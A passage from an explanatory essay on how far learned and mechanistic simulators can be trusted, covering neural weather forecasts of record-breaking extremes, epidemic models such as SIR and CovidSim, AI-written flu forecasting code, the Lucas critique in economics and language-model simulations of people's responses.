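An ensemble avoids this by producing many forecasts, each a possible course of the weather. A good ensemble would show 45 million in about 30% of its members. The early neural models gave a single forecast, but most of the leading ones of 2025 and 2026 produce ensembles. Much of the dispute over extremes comes from confusing the two kinds of model.

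### Storms that the network has never seen

A direct way to test extrapolation is to remove the strongest events from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (*PNAS*, 2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early neural weather model, on ERA5 data. One version was trained on all the data, one on data without category 3 to 5 cyclones, and others on data that lacked those cyclones in only one ocean basin. They then tested each version on real category 5 storms.

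All versions were about equally accurate on global weather. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one basin had some skill at forecasting them in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

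A later study by some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in a real event. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest value in the training data. GraphCast forecast the storm about eight days ahead, while another neural model, FuXi, predicted the storm but underestimated the rain. The researchers attributed GraphCast's success to comparable storms from other regions in its training data and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

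Training on other regions can help a lot because it gives the network many more examples of rare storms. A storm that hits a given place once a century on average has about a one in three chance of appearing in 40 years of its records ($1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$). A hundred similar places with independent weather would be expected to have about 40 such storms between them over the same period. The 40 million cubic metres forecast for the reservoir exceed anything in its own records, but the network's training data may include dozens of comparable storms from elsewhere. Those examples help only if this storm develops as they did, and the hills around the dam remain outside the simulator's validity domain until someone has compared its forecasts with large storms there.

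A storm can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did poorly on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

Nobody knows exactly how often the rarest weather events should occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, therefore treated a simple physics-based climate model as the real world. They trained a neural model on 100 years of its output and used both to simulate 50,000 summers. For week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest, the neural model's estimates of how often a given temperature recurs were wrong even for events expected every few decades. Its estimate for France matched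 the physics-based model's at about 2,000 years, but only because the two models' curves happened to cross there.

The same neural model was still useful for choosing which physics-based simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 simulations with the physics-based model and regularly used the neural model to forecast which ones were likely to produce a heat wave. They duplicated those, stopped others and corrected the estimated probabilities for this selection. The physics-based model still computed every heat wave, and the estimates were accurate for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. For the rarest events, the method needed roughly a hundredth of the usual computation. The estimates are accurate relative to the physics-based model, which may itself misjudge real heat waves.

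### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

The best-known result against neural weather models comes from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, 2026). Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based model HRES on heat, cold and wind that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. The neural models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. The researchers concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation.

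Van Velthoven and colleagues object that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. In the earlier example, the best average forecast is 17 million, which is 28 million too low whenever the storm hits. If only days with great storms are selected, such a forecast always falls short, and by more for larger storms. Growing errors are therefore not evidence that the neural models can't extrapolate, although this objection doesn't show that they can.

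Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, reproduced HRES's advantage on record-breaking days and also examined false alarms. The results below are averaged over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
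| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES ranks first on a score that counts only days with record-breaking weather, which leaves out its false alarms. At longer range, it ranks last on another common score, which penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Neither score suits dam operation, where missing a storm is much worse than releasing water unnecessarily.

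The rates in the table imply that for every 100 wind records, Aurora misses about 28 more than HRES but raises 56 fewer false alarms. HRES is the better choice if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. For heat records, the threshold is a little over three times as much. If an operator keeps the water unless the forecast shows a dangerous storm, the miss rate is the policy's false-pass rate, which on these figures is lower with HRES.

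This comparison uses the forecasts without correcting their biases, but an operator who knows that a model makes storms too weak can act at a lower predicted value. When Biegert and colleagues adjusted for such biases, all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's had the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including extremes of rain. But both studies fitted the adjustment to the same events they scored. An operator has to fit it to earlier storms, and the reservoir's records contain none as large as the one approaching.

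### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the difficulty with records also affects neural ensembles. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, over land in 2022. Their main score looks only at the part of the forecast beyond the old record $r$:

$$\int_r^\infty \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz.$$

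Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, $x$ is the value that occurred, and the second term is 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. A forecast gets a worse score if it gives too little probability to a record that occurs or some probability to one that doesn't.

Two days ahead, the neural ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than IFS-ENS on heat records, which were set separately for each place and calendar month. They scored 55% to 62% better on heat that exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations, calculated from that month's highest temperature in each year. They also did well on cold, but their results on wind were mixed. Ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat IFS-ENS on the most extreme winds.

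These figures show that neural models can forecast beyond local records, but they are less reassuring about how well the models forecast the records that occur. Only 28 cases in the test reached the most extreme heat, and neighbouring grid cells in the same heat wave count as separate cases. IFS-ENS gave such heat about eight times the probability that its actual frequency justified, so much of the neural models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than those of IFS-ENS. For extreme cold, however, all four neural ensembles also did better than IFS-ENS on the records that occurred.

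ERA5 defined the records in this test and also supplied most of the training data, which may have favoured the neural models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts against weather station data in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They too found that neural ensembles forecast record heat better than IFS-ENS, even after IFS-ENS was statistically corrected, and missed fewer records.

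*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test for tropical cyclones. It covers three neural ensembles (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2) and 178 storms that reached hurricane strength. The researchers turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much of the probability lay where the storm actually was.

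FGN did better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score, and GenCast did better on 78%. Of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast did better than IFS-ENS on 68%, and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds in the first several days of their forecasts, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analysis had not removed this bias, and the neural models' winds still resembled those in ERA5, which makes cyclones too weak.

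The test included only periods in which a hurricane formed, so it cannot measure how often the models predict hurricanes that never form. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark, TCBench, which had a different result for tracks. A US physics-based ensemble made better probabilistic track forecasts than the neural ensembles tested there.

None of these newer tests repeats the experiment of Sun and colleagues. The developers trained the new ensembles on decades of global weather, including strong cyclones. Success on a 2025 hurricane therefore shows that a model can forecast a new storm similar to those in its training data, but not that it could forecast one stronger than any of them.

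### Whether the model responds like the atmosphere

Another way to look for evidence about unseen weather is to disturb a model and check whether the disturbance spreads as physics requires. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, $\bar{x}$, which is smoother than any real day. The network $N$ would turn it into something else, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

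$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right] + f.$$

The atmosphere now stays at $\bar{x}$ unless disturbed, so any change comes from what the researchers add, either to the starting state or as steady heating $f$.

A local disturbance spread at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected it to affect the whole globe at once because nothing in the training prevents that. When they lowered the pressure surface over the Pacific in still air, the wind first blew towards the low, then turned to run around it within about six hours, as the Earth's rotation requires. A weak tropical low grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below normal, and not at all when they removed the moisture from the air. These results agree with theory and earlier studies, but the researchers did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

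Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, made the missing comparison for another neural model, FuXi. For 12 typhoons outside FuXi's training data, they searched for the small changes in the starting state that would most alter its forecast five days later. They then put the same changes into WRF, a physics-based model, where they also grew faster than random changes. FuXi's sensitivities therefore do not seem to be just quirks of the network. The researchers left moisture out of the search because neural models still do not simulate moist processes well, which matter greatly for rain.

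A small forecast error does not guarantee that a weather model behaves realistically. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) searched ERA5 for conditions that predict how the winds high above the Arctic will develop. They kept 672 relationships that held up across different winters and checked whether three neural models reproduced them in forecasts six to ten days ahead.

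| Model | Average temperature error | Error in the expected Arctic circulation | Same, after conditions that strongly lower the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 °C | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 °C | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 °C | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations of a circulation index. FengWu had the smallest temperature errors, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts followed the relationships more closely. FengWu did worst after the conditions in the last column. The relationships are statistical and may not be causal. Some depend on weeks of earlier weather that is not in the models' input, so a failure can come from missing information as well as from wrong dynamics.

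Predicting the response to outside forcing is a harder test, and it matters more for climate than for next week's weather. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2026) describes an experiment in which Van Loon and colleagues tested ACE2, a neural climate model trained on ERA5. They warmed the sea surface in the model region by region, and the model got the size of the resulting change in the Earth's radiation balance wrong. Other researchers showed in 2025 that this problem can be fixed. In a small artificial system, Falasca found that a network could learn the right responses from undisturbed data if it saw every variable. When some variables were hidden, success depended on which ones it saw and how it represented the rest. This is the same problem of predicting the effects of interventions from observations, but in a system where nobody chooses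 the actions.

Researchers can't warm an ocean to find the right answer, but sometimes they can work it out from undisturbed records. Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, use a result from statistical physics, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. For a single quantity $x$ with a normal distribution around zero, the theorem gives the average response to a small push after time $t$ as

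$$R(t) = \frac{\langle x_t\, x_0 \rangle}{\langle x_0^2 \rangle},$$

where the brackets denote averages over the undisturbed record. If natural warm spells in a stretch of ocean fade to 60% of their strength within a month on average, a small artificial warming should too. A model in which it fades to 20% has the wrong response. The method requires small pushes, a climate that is otherwise steady, and records of all the variables that matter. Falasca and Zanna used it to check a small model of the tropical climate over 12 months. The model's responses had roughly the right pattern, and they came much closer in size when the researchers gave it a memory of past states.

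### Using such a forecast for the release

The reservoir operator needs to know the probability of a very large inflow, but not how the atmosphere responds to an action, because opening the gates won't change the storm. A good average score justifies using a neural model for ordinary inflows, which make up most of the average. For a rare storm, it justifies taking the forecast seriously, but not treating a forecast of moderate rain as proof that keeping the water is safe.

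The evidence is best for forecasts of where a cyclone will go, which help in deciding when to prepare. There is much less evidence for forecasts of how much rain will fall on one group of hills. Most of these tests measured temperature, wind or position, and van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells about 170 km from north to south, larger than many catchments. Before relying on the model, the dam's owner should run it on the largest past storms in the region that were not in its training data, and on storms in similar catchments. The owner should then count how often it failed to predict an inflow above 30 million cubic metres, the amount that fills the lake to the crest if no water is released.

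Suppose 4 of 50 ensemble members exceed that amount, a probability of 8%. ArchesWeatherGen's probabilities for the most extreme heat were only 0.64 times the actual frequency. If the neural model had the same bias for great storms, the real risk would average 12.5% when the forecast was 8%, and an operator who releases water at a risk of 10% would wrongly hold it back by relying on the forecast.

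Running a physics-based model alongside the learned one offers some protection. Biegert and colleagues found that HRES caught 38% of wind records and Aurora caught 10%. An operator who acted on a warning from either would catch between 38% and 48%, depending on how many records both models caught, but would also get more false alarms. Both models started from the same ECMWF analysis and would share any error in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

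Neural models can also supply storms for testing a release plan. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a model that combines physics with a neural network to search for small changes to the state of the atmosphere two days before Hurricane Fiona's landfall in 2022. With these changes, the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a similar storm. The grid was too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core, and the method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. Testing the plan against a storm made this way for the reservoir could show that a release of 20 million cubic metres would be too small, but the operator would need other evidence to decide whether to prepare for that storm.

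## Epidemic and economic models, whose subjects react

People, unlike the weather, can react to a forecast. A forecast of crowded hospitals may persuade people to stay at home, which leaves the hospitals emptier than predicted. A simulator of an epidemic or an economy therefore has to model how people will respond to the proposed action, to one another and sometimes to the published forecast. Past records seldom show that response, especially for an action nobody has tried.

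### A fit that holds until people change their habits

The simplest epidemic model, the SIR model, goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick. It divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ susceptible, $I$ infected and $R$ recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected people recover. The reproduction number, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the number of people one infected person infects at the start of the epidemic.

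Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.2 per day, so people stay infectious for five days on average and $R_0$ is 2. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - \gamma = 0.2$ per day and double every three and a half days. In a large city with 100 infected people, the model predicts about 6,700 after three weeks. But $\beta$ depends on how often people meet as well as on the virus. If alarming news leads them to cut their contacts by a quarter, $\beta$ drops to 0.3, and about 820 people are infected after three weeks. The prediction is then about eight times too high, even if the model fitted the first weeks of the epidemic perfectly.

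The same problem affects estimates of a measure's effect. Suppose the city closes its schools in the week of the alarming news, and $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A modeller who compares the two values will conclude that closing schools stops the growth. If fear caused half of the drop, closing schools next winter, when nobody is afraid, will lower $\beta$ only to 0.3, and infections will still double every week. Fear is a confounder here, as severity was in the hospital example, but hardly anyone records it.

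A modeller can make people in the model react, for example with

$$\beta(I) = \frac{\beta_0}{1 + I/I^*},$$

so that they halve their contacts once $I^*$ people are infected. With $\beta_0 = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, and ignoring immunity for simplicity, infections level off at $I^*$, where $\beta$ has fallen to 0.2. Now an AI proposes masks that cut transmission per contact by 25%. A model that treats the observed 0.2 as fixed gives 0.15 with masks, so infections shrink by about 5% a day until the epidemic dies out. In the model with reacting people, they start to meet more often as infections fall, and the epidemic settles at half its previous level. Before the masks, both models produce the same flat curve and fit the records equally well. Choosing between them requires evidence on how strongly people react to infections, which may change as they tire of taking precautions.

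### Forecasts and scenarios

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supports public hubs where research teams submit forecasts every week. CDC's *Behind the Model* says the agency started its flu challenge, FluSight, in 2013 and began supporting the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2020. Teams in the COVID-19 hub predict hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each prediction they submit 23 quantiles, the values they expect the outcome to stay below with given probabilities. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble.

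The hub scores forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. It is built from the score of a single interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

A team that gives an 80% interval of 100 to 150 admissions scores 50 if 130 people arrive and 250 if 170 do. A more cautious team with an interval of 60 to 200 scores 140 in both cases. The score therefore penalizes vague forecasts, but less than confident ones that turn out wrong. The full score is a weighted average over eleven such intervals and the error of the median.

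Influenza forecasts can be checked against outcomes within weeks, so evidence accumulates quickly. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten seasons of submissions from statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models.

A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, without claiming that they will. CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* treats such projections as a separate product from forecasts. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the agency modelled COVID-19 admissions for the winter of 2025–26 with and without a new variant that partly escapes immunity. The first results indicated that such a variant could change the height of the peak but not its timing.

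Checking an AI's proposal usually means comparing scenarios. Suppose a simulator projects 2,000 hospital admissions if schools stay open and 1,400 if they close. The city closes them, and its hospitals admit 1,450 people. The second projection was good, but the projected benefit of 600 fewer admissions depends on both, and nobody can observe what would have happened with schools open. There might have been only 1,500 admissions. The same kind of missing outcome made the worst-case limits on a drug's effect so wide.

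A separate US project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, has collected projections for months ahead since December 2020. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (2023), Emily Howerton and colleagues compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened, then judged the models on the periods when the two were close. Scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. During those periods, an ensemble of the models was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should.

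That ensemble averaged the models' probabilities, which preserves their disagreement, and the disagreement is worth keeping for a decision about schools. If one model predicts about 100 admissions and another about 300, the average gives each outcome a probability of one half. Averaging the quantiles would produce a confident forecast of about 200, which neither model supports. Howerton's evaluation is the best evidence that scenario models can work months ahead, but it tests the projection whose conditions came closest to occurring, not the difference between two scenarios, which is the effect of the action.

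### Imperial College's CovidSim

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, an analysis of measures against COVID-19. The group's simulator, later released as CovidSim, places simulated people on a map according to real population density and models their contacts in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Its results indicated that up to half a million people in the UK could die if nobody took any measures. The University of Cambridge notes that people have cited this estimate as a main reason for the lockdown that soon followed.

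The group did not release the code immediately. *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) reports that some software engineers who saw a version of it called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Stephen Eglen of Cambridge then reran the released code through Codecheck, a project that tests whether published computations can be repeated. His output was identical to files Ferguson had generated with the same code, and most of his numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9.

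Rerunning a program shows that the published numbers came from it and that nobody mistyped them. It does not verify the code, because a program with a wrong equation gives the same wrong answer every time. Eglen also did not review the epidemiology. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* presented Eglen's check as confirming the "reproducibility and quality" of the code. The claim about reproducibility is fair, but a rerun is poor evidence of quality.

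In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined how much the predictions depend on inputs that nobody knows exactly. They counted 940 input parameters, many of them unused for COVID-19, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that mattered most. They then ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included school and university closures, isolation of suspected cases, household quarantine and social distancing. Closures and distancing began when weekly intensive-care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when they fell below another.

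| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number $R_0$ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Output uncertainty relative to input uncertainty | about 3 times | about 2 times |
| Share of the variance in deaths from three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

The third row compares relative spreads (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the inputs were uncertain by 20% on average, predicted deaths in the stricter scenario would be uncertain by about 60%. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for that scenario. The newer version gave 9,500 with default values, and the average over Edeling's runs was almost twice that. A few runs reached five to six times the Report 9 figure. Two of the three dominant parameters describe how well people keep their distance and how quickly they start to isolate. The third,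 the delay between infection and becoming infectious, mattered mainly at the start.

Actual UK deaths were far higher than the stricter scenario predicted, and the looser scenario's prediction was only somewhat closer. Edeling and colleagues found that the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, so the real one must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed. They concluded that varying a model's parameters is not enough if its scenario or structure may be wrong. However, the comparison with UK deaths is not a clean test of the model, because the government never used those thresholds to switch its measures on and off. Report 9 also had not claimed to predict deaths in the coming months.

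In a 2020 study in the *BMJ*, Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh found that CovidSim would have matched the later data well with an $R_0$ of about 3.5. That value was chosen after the data were known, so the match is calibration rather than validation. They also found that adding school closures to some other measures increased total deaths in the model, because it postponed infections to a larger second wave.

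Even the SIR model, which is far simpler than the 940-parameter CovidSim, shows the danger of doing nothing. With an $R_0$ of 2.4, it predicts that about 88% of the population will eventually be infected. In a population of 66 million, with Report 9's assumption that 0.9% of infected people die, that gives roughly 520,000 deaths. An error by a factor of two or three would not have made inaction look acceptable. The ranking of the milder options, however, depended on timing, compliance and what people would do when the measures ended. CovidSim was probably good enough to rule out inaction, but the evidence for its ranking of the milder options was much weaker.

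### Epidemic forecasts written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model receives a problem, data and a scoring rule, and writes a program. The system runs and scores the program, then chooses an earlier attempt for the model to rewrite, favouring attempts that scored well and attempts it has seldom revisited. The score usually stops improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

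The researchers tested ERA on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, the system selected a program by its score on the previous six weeks and used it for the weeks that followed. Its average WIS was 26, about 10% better than the hub ensemble's 29. In a second experiment, ERA rebuilt eight teams' methods from short public descriptions, and six of the rebuilt versions beat the originals. It also combined methods in pairs, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both methods they were built from. In total, 14 strategies beat the hub's ensemble, though only over three weekly rounds of forecasts. The researchers had tried several dozen strategies, so luck may have helped some of the 14.

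This was also a retrospective test, using data as of 1 May 2025. If those data included later corrections to the weekly counts, ERA had better information than the teams that had forecast live. Google Research (2026) began a stronger test in November 2025, submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC's challenge before anyone knew the outcomes. It later joined the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors.

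*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the AI-written programs consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three viruses. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) ranks Google first on season-average accuracy for each virus. These rankings come from Google and its collaborators. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project and an author of the paper. But the forecasts were submitted in advance and anyone can rescore them against the hospitals' counts, so the result is much harder to doubt than the retrospective one.

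AI-written code can forecast next month's admissions at least as well as expert teams, and a hospital could reasonably use it to plan beds. But this accuracy is little evidence that the code can predict the effect of closing schools. The two methods that appeared most often in the successful hybrids were a seasonal average of past years and a formula that continues recent trends. A program made from only these two doesn't represent schools, so it can't estimate what closing them would do. Aygün and colleagues also distinguish optimising a predictive model from reasoning about causal mechanisms.

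Other systems do write mechanistic models. *EpidemIQs* (2025) presents a team of AI agents that reviews the literature, builds and runs an epidemic model and writes a paper, at about $1.57 per study. Its developers evaluated it on cost, reliability, task success and reviews by human experts and a language model. Reviewers can find a wrong equation, but checking an intervention's predicted effect still requires evidence from a real outbreak.

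### Economies and the Lucas critique

In each simulated quarter of an agent-based economic model, firms might set production based on expected sales, hire workers and pay wages. Households spend part of their income, banks lend to firms that look sound, and everyone revises their expectations. The model calculates national output by adding up this activity. These models are appealing because a slump can develop from the interactions, for instance when a bankrupt firm leaves a bank with losses and the bank stops lending to healthy firms.

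For a long time, agent-based economic models could imitate typical business cycles but were not competitive at forecasting. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Sebastian Poledna and colleagues built a model of Austria with millions of agents, using national accounts, tables of trade between industries, and census and business data. On data not used for fitting, its forecasts could compete with those of two standard kinds of model. One was a vector autoregression, which predicts each economic variable from recent values of all the variables. The other was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives behaviour by assuming that households and firms plan ahead to get the best result for themselves.

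This was an important test for agent-based models to pass. However, the three kinds of model rest on incompatible explanations of the economy and forecast about equally well, so accuracy on past data cannot establish which explanation is right. Poledna and colleagues also used their model to project the effects of Austria's lockdowns. As with the school closure, nobody can observe what would have happened without the lockdowns, so the projected difference cannot be checked.

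Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a well-fitting economic model can fail as soon as a government relies on it. People choose their behaviour partly according to the policy they expect, so a rule fitted under one policy may no longer hold under another. Take a textbook household that plans far ahead and can save or borrow at interest rate $r$. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of any extra income is still there a year later, $\rho^2$ after two years, and so on. The household spends the following part of each extra euro in the first year:

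$$\frac{r}{1 + r - \rho}.$$

With $r = 0.05$ and a one-off payment ($\rho = 0$), this is about 0.048, so the household spends €48 of a €1,000 payment and saves the rest. An economist who has seen only one-off payments will estimate that households spend 5% of what they receive, and the estimate may fit decades of data. If an AI then proposes paying €1,000 every year permanently, $\rho$ becomes 1 and the household spends the whole €1,000. A simulator using the economist's estimate underestimates first-year spending by a factor of about twenty, although the household's preferences have not changed. The difference is smaller for real households, because many cannot borrow and therefore spend even one-off payments quickly, but the simulator still underestimates their spending.

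Economists responded by building models, such as DSGE models, from preferences and technology, which they hoped would stay fixed when policy changed. The problem remains, because these models still have to assume how people form expectations, and many households don't plan as the models require. Agent-based models often use rules of thumb, which are more realistic in ordinary times. But unless the agents can learn, their rules stay the same when policy changes, which is the flaw Lucas warned about.

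The critique also matters less for small changes. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in *Modest policy interventions* (2003) that a fitted model can still be useful when an action is too ordinary to change people's beliefs about policy. In most years, a quarter-point change in interest rates is ordinary enough, unlike abolishing cash.

A further difficulty is that very different agents can add up to the same total. Suppose that households spend 60 cents of every extra euro on average. Perhaps half of them, the poorer half, spend everything and the rest spend 20%:

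$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6.$$

Or perhaps only the poorest fifth spend everything and the rest spend 50%:

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

Both versions fit the national statistics. If an AI proposes sending €100 million to the poorer half, the first version predicts €100 million of spending and the second €70 million. A large model has hundreds of such choices, and a longer series of national totals may not distinguish between them. Surveys of individual households would quickly do so in this case, which is a good reason to use detailed data, as Poledna and colleagues did. Because different settings can fit the same history, a modeller should also run a proposal under many of them and report the range of results, instead of running only the best fit.

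### People played by language models

Some recent models use a language model in place of written rules for their agents. The simulation describes the situation in words, and the language model responds as a household, a voter or a company would. (In the use that Feldkamp and colleagues describe, a language model instead writes the rules once and ordinary code then runs them.) Replacing the rules with a language model is a possible way around the Lucas critique, because a fitted rule has no input for a policy that nobody has tried, but a language model can take its announcement as input and generate a response.

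Simulated responses can be tested against those of real people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Its answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second. The researchers also repeated five published experiments. Four of the five effects appeared among the human participants, and the same four among the simulated ones, but five experiments are too few to estimate how often the two groups would agree.

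*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from 19 preregistered studies comparing people with their language-model twins. Many of the studies covered topics absent from the data used to build the twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, but the correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low if the accuracy measure gives credit for close answers. For example, if people answer 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale and every twin answers 5, each twin is close to its human, but its answer doesn't show how that human differs from others. Personas based only on demographics were just as accurate, although the twins' more detailed data improved the correlation.

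Even when a policy affects millions, errors in simulating individuals often don't average out if people react to one another, though they do in a simple opinion poll. An example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978 can be applied to a bank. Imagine 100 depositors, of whom the first withdraws regardless, the second withdraws once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 withdraw. If the second depositor waits for two others instead of one, only the first withdraws. If every simulated depositor has roughly the average threshold of 50, nobody withdraws and the bank looks safe. Too little variety among agents is a known fault of language models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and others on this.

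Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed this literature in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that many studies validated their simulations only by judging subjectively that the agents' behaviour was believable, and that even the most rigorous validation was inadequate. They expect language models to worsen the old problems of agent-based models, because nobody can inspect why an agent acted as it did. Believability is a particularly weak test here, since language models learn from human writing to produce text that sounds plausible.

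The best evidence that language models can simulate people's reactions comes from randomised experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, which it could not have memorised.

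These are effects of interventions, so the result avoids the confounding that weakens most records. It suggests that the simulator could sensibly be used to screen many versions of a message before testing the promising ones on people. But correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, so a simulator that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the real results. The outcomes were also survey responses to short texts, and people may answer a question about withdrawing their savings differently from how they would act if a queue formed outside the bank.

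### What a simulated market for AI systems can show

Dave and colleagues give a careful example of using such a model. They simulated the market for AI systems over 40 monthly rounds, with six companies, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a regulator, funders, media and 51 groups of customers. Language models planned for the companies, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules governed the customers and the scoring. They asked what happens when the benchmark organisation keeps a benchmark's questions secret. One would expect secrecy to bring scores closer to user satisfaction, because companies can no longer tailor their systems to the test.

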